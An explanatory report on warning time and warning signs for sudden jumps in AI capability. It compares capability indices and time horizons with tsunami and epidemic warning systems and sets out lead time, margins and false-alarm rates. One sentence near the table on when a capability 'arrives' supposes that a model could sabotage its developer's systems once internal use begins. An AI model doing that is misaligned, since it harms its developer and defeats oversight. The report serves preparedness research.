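# Warning Time and Warning Signs for Sudden Jumps in AI Capability

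## What a warning system does and what counts as a capability jump

Warning of a sudden jump in AI capability means noticing that AI systems can do, or will soon be able to do, something with serious consequences, early enough for people to protect themselves. If an AI system suddenly became able to break into well-defended computer networks or guide an amateur through making a pathogen, who would know, how early would they know, and could they still act? The pace of AI progress makes it harder to act in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

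### The parts of a warning system

Warning systems for natural hazards are much older than AI and supply most of the vocabulary used here. *Early warning system*, the official definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists four elements: knowledge of the hazard and whom it would hurt; monitoring and forecasting; communication of a clear warning by an official source; and preparedness to respond. It adds that failure in one element, or poor coordination between them, could stop the whole system from working.

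The four elements work in series, so the system fails if any one of them fails. A perfect river gauge saves nobody if the siren is broken or residents don't know where to go. Suppose each element works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The whole system then works 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. Spending more on the strongest element would raise that figure only slightly.

Each element has its own weak point in the case of AI. Knowledge of the hazard depends largely on testing, and tests are lopsided evidence. The think tank Centre for Future Generations explains why in CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*: if a model does something once in a hundred tests, testers have strong evidence that it can, but if it never does, they have learned only about those hundred scenarios. Nor does anyone hold a full list of the abilities worth testing for. (Older systems share this trouble.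 According to UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All*, fewer than half of the countries that have warning systems have access to appropriate risk information.)

Communication can fail even when the developer reports what it knows. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* described a US federal bureau that received developers' reports on dangerous capabilities but had neither the mandate nor the resources to coordinate a response, and that shared little with other agencies. The memo also said it was unclear who should respond to particular threats. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) likewise argues that governments in general need to decide who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise, well before a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

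### Lead time, margin and false alarms

The example of a town on a river can define the remaining terms. A gauge upstream measures the height of the water. That height is the *indicator*, a quantity that people track because it tends to change before the event. The town has agreed in advance to evacuate when the water passes a red mark, which is the *trigger*.

Suppose a river gauge shows the first detectable rise six hours before a flood reaches a town's houses. The *lead time*, from the first detectable sign to the harmful effect, is six hours. The *response time* is how long the town needs to read the gauge, report the rise, confirm it, decide what to do and move people out. If that takes four hours, the *margin*, which is lead time minus response time, is two hours. If the mayor waits three more hours for a second opinion, the margin falls to minus one hour, and the evacuation finishes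 an hour after the flood arrives even though the gauge worked.

Suppose the gauge has ten years of records, with floods in 10 of the 120 months. The alarm preceded eight of the ten floods, so its *hit rate* is 80%. It also rang in 11 of the 110 months without a flood, so its *false alarm rate* is 10%. But 58% of its alarms were false, because it rang 19 times and 11 of those were in months without a flood. The gap between the 10% and 58% figures widens as the event becomes rarer. Writers on warning systems use both measures, and confusing them can make a system look far better or far worse than it is.

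The town can lower the red mark to get earlier warnings and miss fewer floods, but residents will then evacuate unnecessarily more often. After enough false alarms, some will stay home when warned.

### How researchers measure AI capability

No single gauge exists for AI. The systems that matter most for warning are *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. The basic tool for measuring them is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so high that the test can no longer distinguish between them.

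A *capabilities index* gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The main public one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, draws on 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Because many models have been tested on several overlapping benchmarks, a computer can solve for all the capabilities and difficulties at once. We can then compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The method assumes that one number can sum up a model. Ho and colleagues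 concede that this is not strictly true. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted and worse on one involving images.

The *time horizon* has more intuitive units. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures it. METR pays skilled people to do a range of mainly software tasks and times them, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. The 50% is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon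 of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have doubled around every 7 months over the long run, and perhaps every 3.5 months since 2024, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers. This growth has made measurement harder. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

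A warning system can seemingly rely on METR's time horizon data more for the speed of progress than for the level of capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A trigger set at "a horizon of 40 hours" would therefore be less reliable than one set at "a doubling time under three months".

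Even speed needs careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty climbs steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no existing scale guarantees that one more unit always means the same amount of extra capability, so claims about big leaps and small steps have no firm basis. This objection is strong against statements about trends, but much weaker when the question is whether a model can now do a particular dangerous thing.

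### Three kinds of jump

A *capability jump* is a rise in what AI systems can do that is well above the previous trend or that makes a new use or harm practical. The term covers three different events, which require different kinds of monitoring.

**A break in a measured trend** occurs when the index or time horizon suddenly lands well above the line through earlier models. Progress may then continue at the old speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that public data alone allow this reading of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind the jump of spring 2026. The first sign of such a break is usually the model itself, so an indicator based on scores for finished models gives almost no lead time.

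**Steady progress that crosses a practical threshold.** A benchmark score can jump while the underlying trend stays steady, because the score follows an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year on their index. On a hypothetical benchmark with a steepness of 8, that rise lifts the score from 10% to 90% in a single year, even though the index climbs no faster than it did the year before. With a steepness of 2, the same climb takes four years. Epoch AI plots these curves for real benchmarks, and where a curve is steep, a small rise in the index brings a large rise in the score. Someone who needs a task done reliably then finds a tool useless one year and dependable the next. This kind of jump is, in principle, the easiest to foresee, but only if someone has worked out beforehand where the threshold lies, and often nobody has.

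**A lasting increase in the rate of progress** makes every later threshold arrive sooner, even if no single model looks surprising. Suppose a dangerous level is 1.1 units above today's frontier and progress runs at 0.55 units a year, which puts it two years away. If the rate doubles today and analysts take three months to notice, they will then have nine months left instead of the 21 they expected.

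Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the rate of capability growth and found that their method detected it within two to three months under moderate noise. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. They recommend using it only as a prompt for closer investigation. In real data, the method found a change in April 2024, when the yearly rise went from 0.352 to 0.689 units. That is a factor of 1.95, just under their threshold of two, so even a real acceleration of that size would not have triggered an alarm.

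A one-off jump and a faster trend can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible curves on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them. In the best fit, reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may apply to a narrower range of tasks than it appears to.

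Whether people see a single step or an acceleration depends partly on which models they can see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Mowshowitz argues that when the unreleased models are added to the chart, it shows an acceleration instead of a single step at Mythos. Outsiders without the internal data could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed.

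### Four dates on which a capability can "arrive"

"When did it arrive?" has at least four answers for an AI capability.

The earliest date is when the capability first exists in a developer's model. The developer may not recognise it at once. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

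Next comes *internal use*, when the developer uses the model for its own tasks, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, stress that outsiders can observe little of this. A public release leads to user reports, press coverage and independent research, but internal use produces none of these, and staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards. The first two dates can be hard to separate because staff may start using a model before it is finished. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used Mythos during the later stages of its development.

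Most people date a capability jump from the model's public release, which can come well after the developer has the model. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and refinement before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some models may never be released. Of the 20 researchers in that study who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public deployment.

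The last date is when others can copy the capability, typically with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of these models 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, and another, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Barry found a longer gap for cyber capabilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Someone who can download a model may still be unable to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model 11 days after opening hosted access, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Theft of a model's weights could let others copy its capabilities before release.

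A made-up case shows how lead time can differ between a developer and outsiders. The developer sees the first sign of a capability, a partial success by an unfinished version, on day 0. Outsiders learn of the capability only at release, on day 110. Both need 60 days to put a protective measure in place.

| Harm becomes possible when... | Day | Developer's lead time | Developer's margin | Outsiders' lead time | Outsiders' margin |
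|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the capability exists | 20 | 20 days | −40 days | none | too late |
| staff use the model internally | 30 | 30 days | −30 days | none | too late |
| the developer releases it | 110 | 110 days | +50 days | 0 days | −60 days |
| others can copy it | 310 | 310 days | +250 days | 200 days | +140 days |

The relevant row depends on the harm. A model can sabotage its developer's systems from the day internal use begins, while a criminal with an ordinary subscription has to wait for release. A group that wants a model without safeguards may have to wait for open weights. If the open-weight copy arrives after 93 days instead of 200, the outsiders' margin before it arrives shrinks from 140 days to 33.

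The table also suggests a remedy, which is to give some outsiders the same early access as the developer. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. When the defender alone gets the new model first, the attacker stays one generation behind, and the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26. The exact figures depend on the paper's calibration, and the benefit depends on defenders being ready to use the head start.

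## Tsunami warning: acting on the first trace and correcting it later

A tsunami warning centre has to send its first alert before anyone knows whether there is a tsunami. Seismometers detect an undersea earthquake within minutes, but centres can tell little from the shaking about how much water the sea floor has pushed up. They therefore base the first alert on weak evidence and revise it as better evidence arrives, while any wave is still crossing the ocean.

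### From the earthquake to the wave forecast

The first stage of a tsunami warning relies on seismic waves, which travel more than ten times as fast as the tsunami (Bernard and Titov, *Evolution of tsunami warning systems and products*, 2015). Japan's first instrumental system, opened in Sendai in 1941, used a seismometer and a chart. Staff looked up the strength of the shaking and the distance to the earthquake, and if the combination looked dangerous, they alerted radio stations and police within 20 minutes. The chart was based on only four past tsunamis, and staff preferred false alarms to missed tsunamis. By 1999 the Japan Meteorological Agency could issue a warning in three minutes. But it still inferred the tsunami from the earthquake, and an earthquake's magnitude is a poor guide to the size of the tsunami.

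The largest earthquakes are the hardest to measure quickly. A large fault can take minutes to finish breaking, and by then waves reflected from deep in the Earth have obscured the signal. Above magnitude 8.5, the first estimate can be off by one unit or more, according to Dengler (2025), in *The Kamchatka tsunami from a U.S. perspective*. Each unit of magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much energy.

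The second stage is to measure the sea itself. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) developed DART, a system in which a recorder on the deep sea floor senses the pressure of the water above it. It can detect a tsunami one centimetre high in 6,000 metres of water, as Bernard, González and colleagues reported in *Early detection and real-time reporting of deep-ocean tsunamis* (2001). The recorder sends its readings by sound to a surface buoy, which relays them by satellite. Warning centres previously relied on coastal tide gauges, but harbours and shallow water distort a wave so much that a gauge in one port is little use for predicting the wave's height in another.

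This accuracy takes time, because staff must wait for the wave to reach a sensor. Sensors close to the fault shorten the wait, but a tsunami travels as a beam that is narrow near its source, so detecting it there takes more buoys. González, Bernard and colleagues, in *The NTHMP Tsunameter Network*, put the necessary spacing at 200 to 400 km for a magnitude 8 earthquake, which meant at least 25 to 50 stations around the Pacific at a time when NOAA had six.

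Missing data can also mislead staff. Early sensors sent detailed data only when the water level changed by more than about 3 cm, and one at the edge of the tsunami's beam might measure a smaller change while a destructive wave passed by. González and colleagues wanted staff to be able to request data from any buoy, so that they would cancel a warning based on a measurement rather than just because no buoy had reported anything.

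In the third stage, computer models turn the readings into forecasts for particular coasts. Arrival times are the easy part, because the speed of a tsunami in the open ocean depends on gravity (g) and the depth of the water:

speed = √(g × depth)

In water 5,500 metres deep, a tsunami travels at roughly 840 km/h. At that speed, a wave from Kamchatka, in the far east of Russia, takes about six hours to cover the 5,000 km to Hawaii.

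Wave heights are harder to predict. NOAA keeps a library of pre-computed waves, each from one patch of a fault, and analysts combine them until the result matches the buoy readings. UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission describes this method in *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025). For eight tsunamis between 2006 and 2010, Bernard and Titov report about 80% agreement between experimental forecasts and coastal gauge readings. In 2011, forecasters used readings from four buoys near Japan to predict the flooding at Kahului, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, six hours before the wave arrived.

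### What false alarms cost

NOAA developed the deep-sea sensors largely because of false alarms. In 1986, officials in Hawaii responded to a warning by evacuating Waikiki and sending all state employees home, and the traffic left cars stuck inside the evacuation zones. The tsunami arrived when predicted but did not flood the land. The state put the cost at about $41 million, according to Bernard and Titov, and NOAA began its research programme the following year.

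Bernard and colleagues estimated in 2001 that about 75% of tsunami alarms since 1975 had been false. Bernard and Titov give the same figure for the Pacific system, and they count an alarm as false when people evacuate but the tsunami causes no flooding. The 75%, like the 58% in the river town example, is the share of alarms that proved false.

González and colleagues report that Hawaii later estimated its average loss from one false alarm at $58.2 million in 1996 dollars. If three in four Hawaiian evacuations were false, the state would lose about $175 million to false alarms for every real flood. That may be worth paying to escape a wave that could kill thousands. But a new sensor cost about $250,000, plus ship time at $22,000 a day, so it could pay for itself by preventing just a few unnecessary evacuations.

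An earthquake struck in the Aleutian Islands at 06:43 UTC on 17 November 2003, and staff issued a tsunami warning for Alaska at 07:07. A sensor then recorded a wave of only 2 cm, and staff cancelled the warning at 08:12, early enough to avert evacuations in Alaska and Hawaii. González and colleagues list five earlier cases in which the sensors helped, but in most of these the readings only supported a decision not to warn.

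After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the United States expanded its network of tsunami buoys from six to 39, then struggled to keep it running. The National Research Council's *Tsunami Warning and Preparedness* (2011), a review requested by Congress, found that the buoys lasted a little over a year on average, against a design life of four. HeraldNet's *U.S. tsunami warning system unreliable, report finds* reported that 30% or more were out of action at any given time, and that the reviewers concluded the warning centres could not depend on the network for forecasting. The project's manager replied that things had improved since the reviewers' visit.

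Money remained a problem. A week after Japan's tsunami of March 2011, seven buoys were not working, and a temporary budget law kept the weather service from paying for the ship time to repair them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Tsunami Programs* (2011). PEER, a campaign group for public employees, later counted a third of the stations out of service (*Outages Spread in Critical Tsunami Warning System*). Governments tend to build warning systems just after a disaster, and each of the six that Bernard and Titov list followed a major tsunami, but the buoys also need maintenance in the years between disasters.

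### Kamchatka, July 2025

The magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka on 29 July 2025 tested all three stages. The times below come from the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission and from *PTWC Response as a US TWC* by McCreery, director of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (PTWC) in Hawaii.

| Time after the earthquake | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 min | A seismic alarm alerts US staff |
| 10 min | PTWC puts the magnitude at 8.0 and Hawaii under a watch |
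| 35 min | The wave at the nearest buoy peaks at almost 0.9 m |
| 52 min | PTWC raises the magnitude to 8.7 |
| 1 h 18 min | PTWC upgrades Hawaii to a warning |
| 5 h 45 min | The first waves reach Hawaii, where the highest gauge reading is 1.74 m |
| 6 h 59 min | PTWC gives the magnitude as 8.8 and leaves its forecast unchanged |
| 9 h 14 min | PTWC downgrades Hawaii to an advisory |
| 19 h 34 min | PTWC cancels the advisory |

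The first magnitude estimate was 0.8 units too low, which means the earthquake released about 16 times as much energy as that estimate implied. The rupture lasted more than three minutes, and the energy release peaked only after about two. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) also gave a depth of 74 km, more than twice the later estimates. Both errors made a large tsunami look less likely.

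PTWC did not need the right magnitude at that point because it had an alert level, the watch, for uncertain cases. As Dengler explains, a watch means there is a good chance of a warning or advisory but still time to evaluate first. Staff used that time to fit one wave model to the buoy reading and rerun another over the whole Pacific, then set the alert levels from the results. *Review of Recent Events and RMI Response* (2026), a training presentation for the Marshall Islands, describes these steps.

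Upgrading the watch to a warning took 68 minutes of the almost six hours of lead time, and left nearly four and a half hours to evacuate. The magnitude estimate reached its final value only after the first waves had hit Hawaii. By then the forecast was based on measurements of the wave itself, so the correction made no difference.

Some countries wrongly treated the first estimate as an all-clear. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission surveyed 46 governments, and 30 replied. New Zealand's emergency agency announced about half an hour after the earthquake that there was no tsunami threat, because its scientific advisers had used an estimated magnitude of 8.0. The agency reversed the announcement about 50 minutes later. Fiji also announced no threat, then issued a watch 2 hours 16 minutes after the earthquake. Both countries were far enough from the earthquake to have time to correct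 the mistake.

Other messages arrived late or contradicted each other. Indonesia received PTWC's first message after 27 minutes. Australians saw PTWC's marine threat alongside their own government's "no threat". For the Solomon Islands, PTWC predicted waves of 1 to 3 metres and the Japanese-run regional centre predicted 0.3 to 1 metre. The waves measured 0.3 to 0.5 metres. Kiribati and Vanuatu reported taking their first action about 14 hours after PTWC's messages reached them. These response times may be unreliable, since Fiji reported more than 12 hours although it had logged a watch long before that.

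In Hawaii the forecast was good, but the evacuation covered too large an area. Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, argues that PTWC had identified the north- and west-facing harbours as most at risk, while civil defence officials kept the sirens and evacuations statewide. Flooding reached only car parks and marinas on the islands' northern sides, but hospitals cancelled operations and traffic came to a standstill across Oahu. One reader replied that tsunamis can wrap around an island and that forecasters cannot tell from deep-ocean readings what will happen on a particular beach, which is a reasonable defence of evacuating widely.

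California had a similar problem for a more procedural reason. Dengler explains that the centres must issue the same alert for the whole coast between two fixed points, so a forecast of five-foot surges at one town put much of Humboldt County under a warning, though most of that area was unlikely to see waves above a foot. The same alarm can therefore be right for one harbour and false for the next, which a single figure like 75% doesn't show.

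### Do false alarms make people ignore the next one?

Many specialists think false alarms make people less likely to heed later tsunami warnings. Bernard and Titov write that the warnings lost their credibility because of the 1986 evacuation, and Businger fears that people will become inured to them after 2025. These judgements are plausible and come from people close to the events, but they don't measure how many people did not evacuate the next time.

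The response in 2025 is, if anything, evidence against the idea that false alarms make people less likely to comply. Hawaii had been through decades of false alarms, yet its roads still filled with people leaving, many of them from places that were never in danger. Some coastal villages in American Samoa moved to higher ground after only an advisory, according to the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission. But Dengler notes that some people who should have evacuated did not, and nobody knows how many of them stayed because of an earlier false alarm. The expense and disruption of false alarms are well documented, but the loss of compliance is still a hypothesis. A proper test would compare people who had been through a false alarm with similar people who had not.

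### Coasts with no time to confirm

Two-stage warning needs an institution to run it, and the Indian Ocean had no regional warning system in 2004. The tsunami that began off Sumatra that year killed more than 235,000 people. Most died in Indonesia, close to the source, but the National Research Council notes deaths as far away as Somalia. The waves took hours to reach Somalia, so a regional system could have warned people there before they arrived. Even the word "tsunami" was unfamiliar in many countries around the ocean.

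Japan had a fast and sophisticated warning system in 2011, but its first estimate of the earthquake's magnitude was too low. Its first forecasts of wave height were therefore too low, and people responded without urgency. Bernard and Titov report that when the agency learned the tsunami was much larger, many of its updates failed to reach those at risk. PTWC made the same kind of error in 2025, but Hawaii had nearly six hours to correct it, while the nearest Japanese coasts had well under one hour in 2011. Where the first message may be the only one people receive, it should probably lean towards the worst case.

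Two Indonesian disasters in 2018 left even less opportunity to warn people. A magnitude 7.5 earthquake near Palu, on Sulawesi, set off a tsunami that reached the shore within minutes. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Earthquake off Russian coast prompts tsunami warnings and mass evacuations in Pacific*, underwater landslides made the tsunami worse, and the event exposed serious gaps in rapid detection and communication. Three months later, part of the volcano Anak Krakatau collapsed into the sea between Java and Sumatra, causing a deadly tsunami. There was no large earthquake, so a system that relies on one to trigger a warning had no signal to act on. According to Bernard and Titov, about 20% of tsunamis have causes other than earthquakes.

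Faster instruments will help only some of these coasts. UNESCO wants to confirm tsunamis within ten minutes on high-risk coastlines by 2030, according to Down To Earth's *As Kamchatka records one of history’s strongest quakes* (2025), but a wave that arrives in five minutes would still come before a ten-minute confirmation.

People close to the source therefore learn to treat strong shaking as the warning and head for high ground at once. They need only enough time to get away, because they don't wait for anyone to report the tsunami, confirm it or decide what to do. When a tsunami struck Japan's Sanriku coast in 1896, about 22,000 people died. Another giant tsunami hit the same area in 1933 after violent shaking. Many residents fled uphill, and about 3,000 people died. Bernard and Titov credit the evacuation for the lower toll, although the two waves were not identical. But the rule depends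 on strong shaking, and the shaking in 1896 was extremely weak, so people had little reason to run.

The same advice applies on the Pacific coast of North America, where a nearby fault could send a wave ashore within minutes. "There won't be time for warnings," the chair of the National Research Council's committee told HeraldNet. The committee wanted continuing public education, because tsunamis are so rare that people can forget about them.

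The survey after Kamchatka offers little evidence on whether such teaching works. In 68% of the countries that answered, nobody evacuated before an official warning. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission took this to mean that public education needed strengthening, but most of those countries were too far away for anyone to feel the earthquake. Russia, which was close, relied on an official warning, which its Kamchatka centre issued about six minutes after the earthquake. Evacuations were under way 15 minutes later. The water reached 19 metres above sea level on one nearby island, but Russia reported no casualties.

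### What carries over to AI

Graded alerts would suit AI well. Like the first seismic reading, a surprising benchmark score or a sudden bend in a trend comes early and is often wrong. Ho and colleagues' test for acceleration is prone to false positives, but even it could justify a watch, during which evaluators run deeper tests and those who might have to act get ready. New Zealand's and Fiji's mistakes suggest that preliminary data too weak to support a warning are also too weak to support an all-clear.

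Once oceanographers know where a tsunami started, they can calculate when it will arrive and therefore how long they can wait for confirmation. Hawaii could safely wait 68 minutes for better evidence because PTWC knew the waves were hours away. No such equation gives the time between the first sign of an AI capability and the first harm, which depends on when developers release a model and what people choose to do with it. An evaluator who waits two months for a better test may use up a tenth of the available time or all of it.

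Tsunami centres also find out within a day whether an alarm was right, and they have decades of alarms to learn from. Their raw data are widely available too. About half the countries in the Kamchatka survey acted before PTWC's first message reached them, many using their own seismic networks. With AI, the earliest readings usually come from inside the company building the model.

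## Epidemic warning: finding the first cases and measuring the delay

The first patients in an epidemic usually look like people with an ordinary illness, so no single event starts a warning the way an earthquake does for a tsunami. Doctors recognise an outbreak only after several patients have turned up. Researchers therefore work out afterwards when it began, then count the days until someone noticed it, told others and acted. AI capabilities can also go unnoticed at first.

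### Sources of signal and how long they take

The oldest source of epidemic warning is a doctor who finds a patient's illness odd and reports it, which can happen on the first day or not at all. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 41 health emergencies in five countries. The most common reason for early detection was that a health worker suspected the disease, and officials most often blamed late detection on health workers not suspecting it.

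A laboratory can then identify the cause, but only if staff collect a sample, transport it and have the right test. No ready-made test exists for a new pathogen.

*Syndromic surveillance* counts symptoms rather than diagnoses, so a rise in fevers and coughs shows that something is spreading but doesn't identify it. New York City's health department collected data on emergency department visits daily, with a delay of about one day, while data from the national network of clinics took one to two weeks (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*).

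Other systems scan the media for reports of illness. ProMED's expert moderators sift local news, official reports and messages from observers. GPHIN, run by Canada's public health agency, collects online news in nine languages, and the largely automated HealthMap covers 15. All three can pick up a report within hours, but only after someone has published it.

Wastewater testing looks for a pathogen's genetic material in sewage, so it can reveal infections in people who never see a doctor. Its delay depends on how often staff take samples and how quickly a laboratory processes them. Most tests look only for pathogens chosen in advance.

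*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) measured the delays for 347 outbreaks, counting from the first known symptoms or medical visit. The median delay was 20 days to discovery, 32 days to the first public report, 36 days to laboratory confirmation and 49 days to a report by the World Health Organization (WHO). Someone who waited for WHO's report would typically have learned of an outbreak two and a half weeks later than someone who followed the news. The median time to discovery was 5 days in WHO's Western Pacific region and 27 days in Africa.

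The study covers only outbreaks that eventually reached WHO's public list, so it can show how late the warnings were but not what share of all outbreaks produced one. A study of how quickly evaluators find AI capabilities would have the same gap, because it would leave out any capability that nobody had found.

Faster discovery doesn't always help. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, laboratories could have tested samples from California sooner, and the global alert might then have gone out about a week earlier, on 18 April. But *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* concludes that even this would probably have been too late to contain the virus, which Easter travel had already helped to spread through Mexico and the United States.

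### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to get around the one-to-two-week delay in official flu figures. Its engineers compared 50 million common search terms with the share of doctor visits that involved flu-like illness, and kept the 45 terms that matched best. But they had only 1,152 official data points to match, so some of the 50 million terms were bound to fit by chance. Searches about high school basketball also matched well, because the season, like flu, falls in winter, and the engineers removed them by hand.

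The model did well on the years used to build it and much worse afterwards. Olson and colleagues found that its estimates accounted for 91% of the week-to-week variation in national flu figures during the fitting period, but only 64% once the system was running live. For New York, the share fell from 89% to 3%. When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season, the model registered only 3% of the extra doctor visits nationwide.

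Google then rebuilt the model with about 160 variables, according to *Psychological AI*. When Olson and colleagues checked the new version against the spring 2009 wave, it reproduced 94% of the extra visits. That was an easy test, because the engineers had built the model using data from that wave. In the winter of 2012–13, the live system put the national peak at 10.6% of doctor visits, when the official figure was 6.1%. It also showed the epidemic starting eight weeks too early. Between August 2011 and September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

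Critics in the journal Science in 2014 blamed overfitting and changes to Google's search engine. Google had begun suggesting related searches and offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. The critics also found that three-week-old official data gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Flu Trends did. But combining the two worked better than using either alone, so they concluded that search data should supplement traditional surveillance rather than replace it.

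Google ended Flu Trends in 2015. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) argued that it deserved a better reputation. Earlier studies had compared its estimates with the final official figures, which health agencies did not have when the estimates came out because clinics often report late. A simple correction based on recent official data cut Flu Trends' squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the preliminary official ones. This is a good defence of search data, but a weaker one of the system Google ran, which lacked the correction.

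AI indicators designed after the event can have the same problem. One chosen because it would have flagged Claude Mythos Preview has passed only a retrospective test, like the one the rebuilt Flu Trends passed for spring 2009.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

The dates below come from *COVID-19* (2021), an outside review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, and its companion volume, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). WHO's member states had requested the review.

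| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2019 | Start of the period in which Wuhan hospitals admitted 41 patients who later tested positive |
| 24 December | Doctors send a sample from a patient who isn't responding to treatment to a private laboratory |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia |
| 31 December | A Chinese business outlet reports one of the notices; WHO learns of the outbreak; Wuhan announces 27 cases |
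| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the entire genome |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | Scientists elsewhere can read the genome for the first time |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm publicly that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee splits over declaring an international emergency; Wuhan locks down |
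| 30 January | WHO declares the emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December, 15 days after the start of the admissions period, which was fairly quick compared with the 20-day median for earlier outbreaks. The true delay was longer, because the virus was circulating before those patients reached hospital, and nobody knows exactly when it first infected people. WHO found out in three ways, two of which relied on media reports. ProMED issued an alert based on the business outlet's story, Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to WHO after seeing media reports, and WHO's office in China noticed Wuhan's public bulletin.

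Disclosure was slower. The Wuhan institute sequenced the genome nine days before another laboratory published one that the world could use. The Independent Panel judged that there were signs of spread between people by the end of December, but public confirmation came only on 20 January. In the meantime, WHO warned that such spread was possible but kept reporting that there was no definitive evidence for it. The panel argued that, given what scientists knew about respiratory infections, WHO could have told countries to assume it was happening. People could easily mistake the lack of evidence for reassurance, as they could with the early magnitude readings off Kamchatka.

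China's government disputes the charge of slow disclosure. In April 2025 its State Council Information Office published a white paper, *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025), and its National Health Commission (2025) told the press that China had been "open and transparent in sharing information" since the outbreak began. Wuhan's bulletin of 31 December partly supports that claim, but the nine days before a genome became public are harder to reconcile with it.

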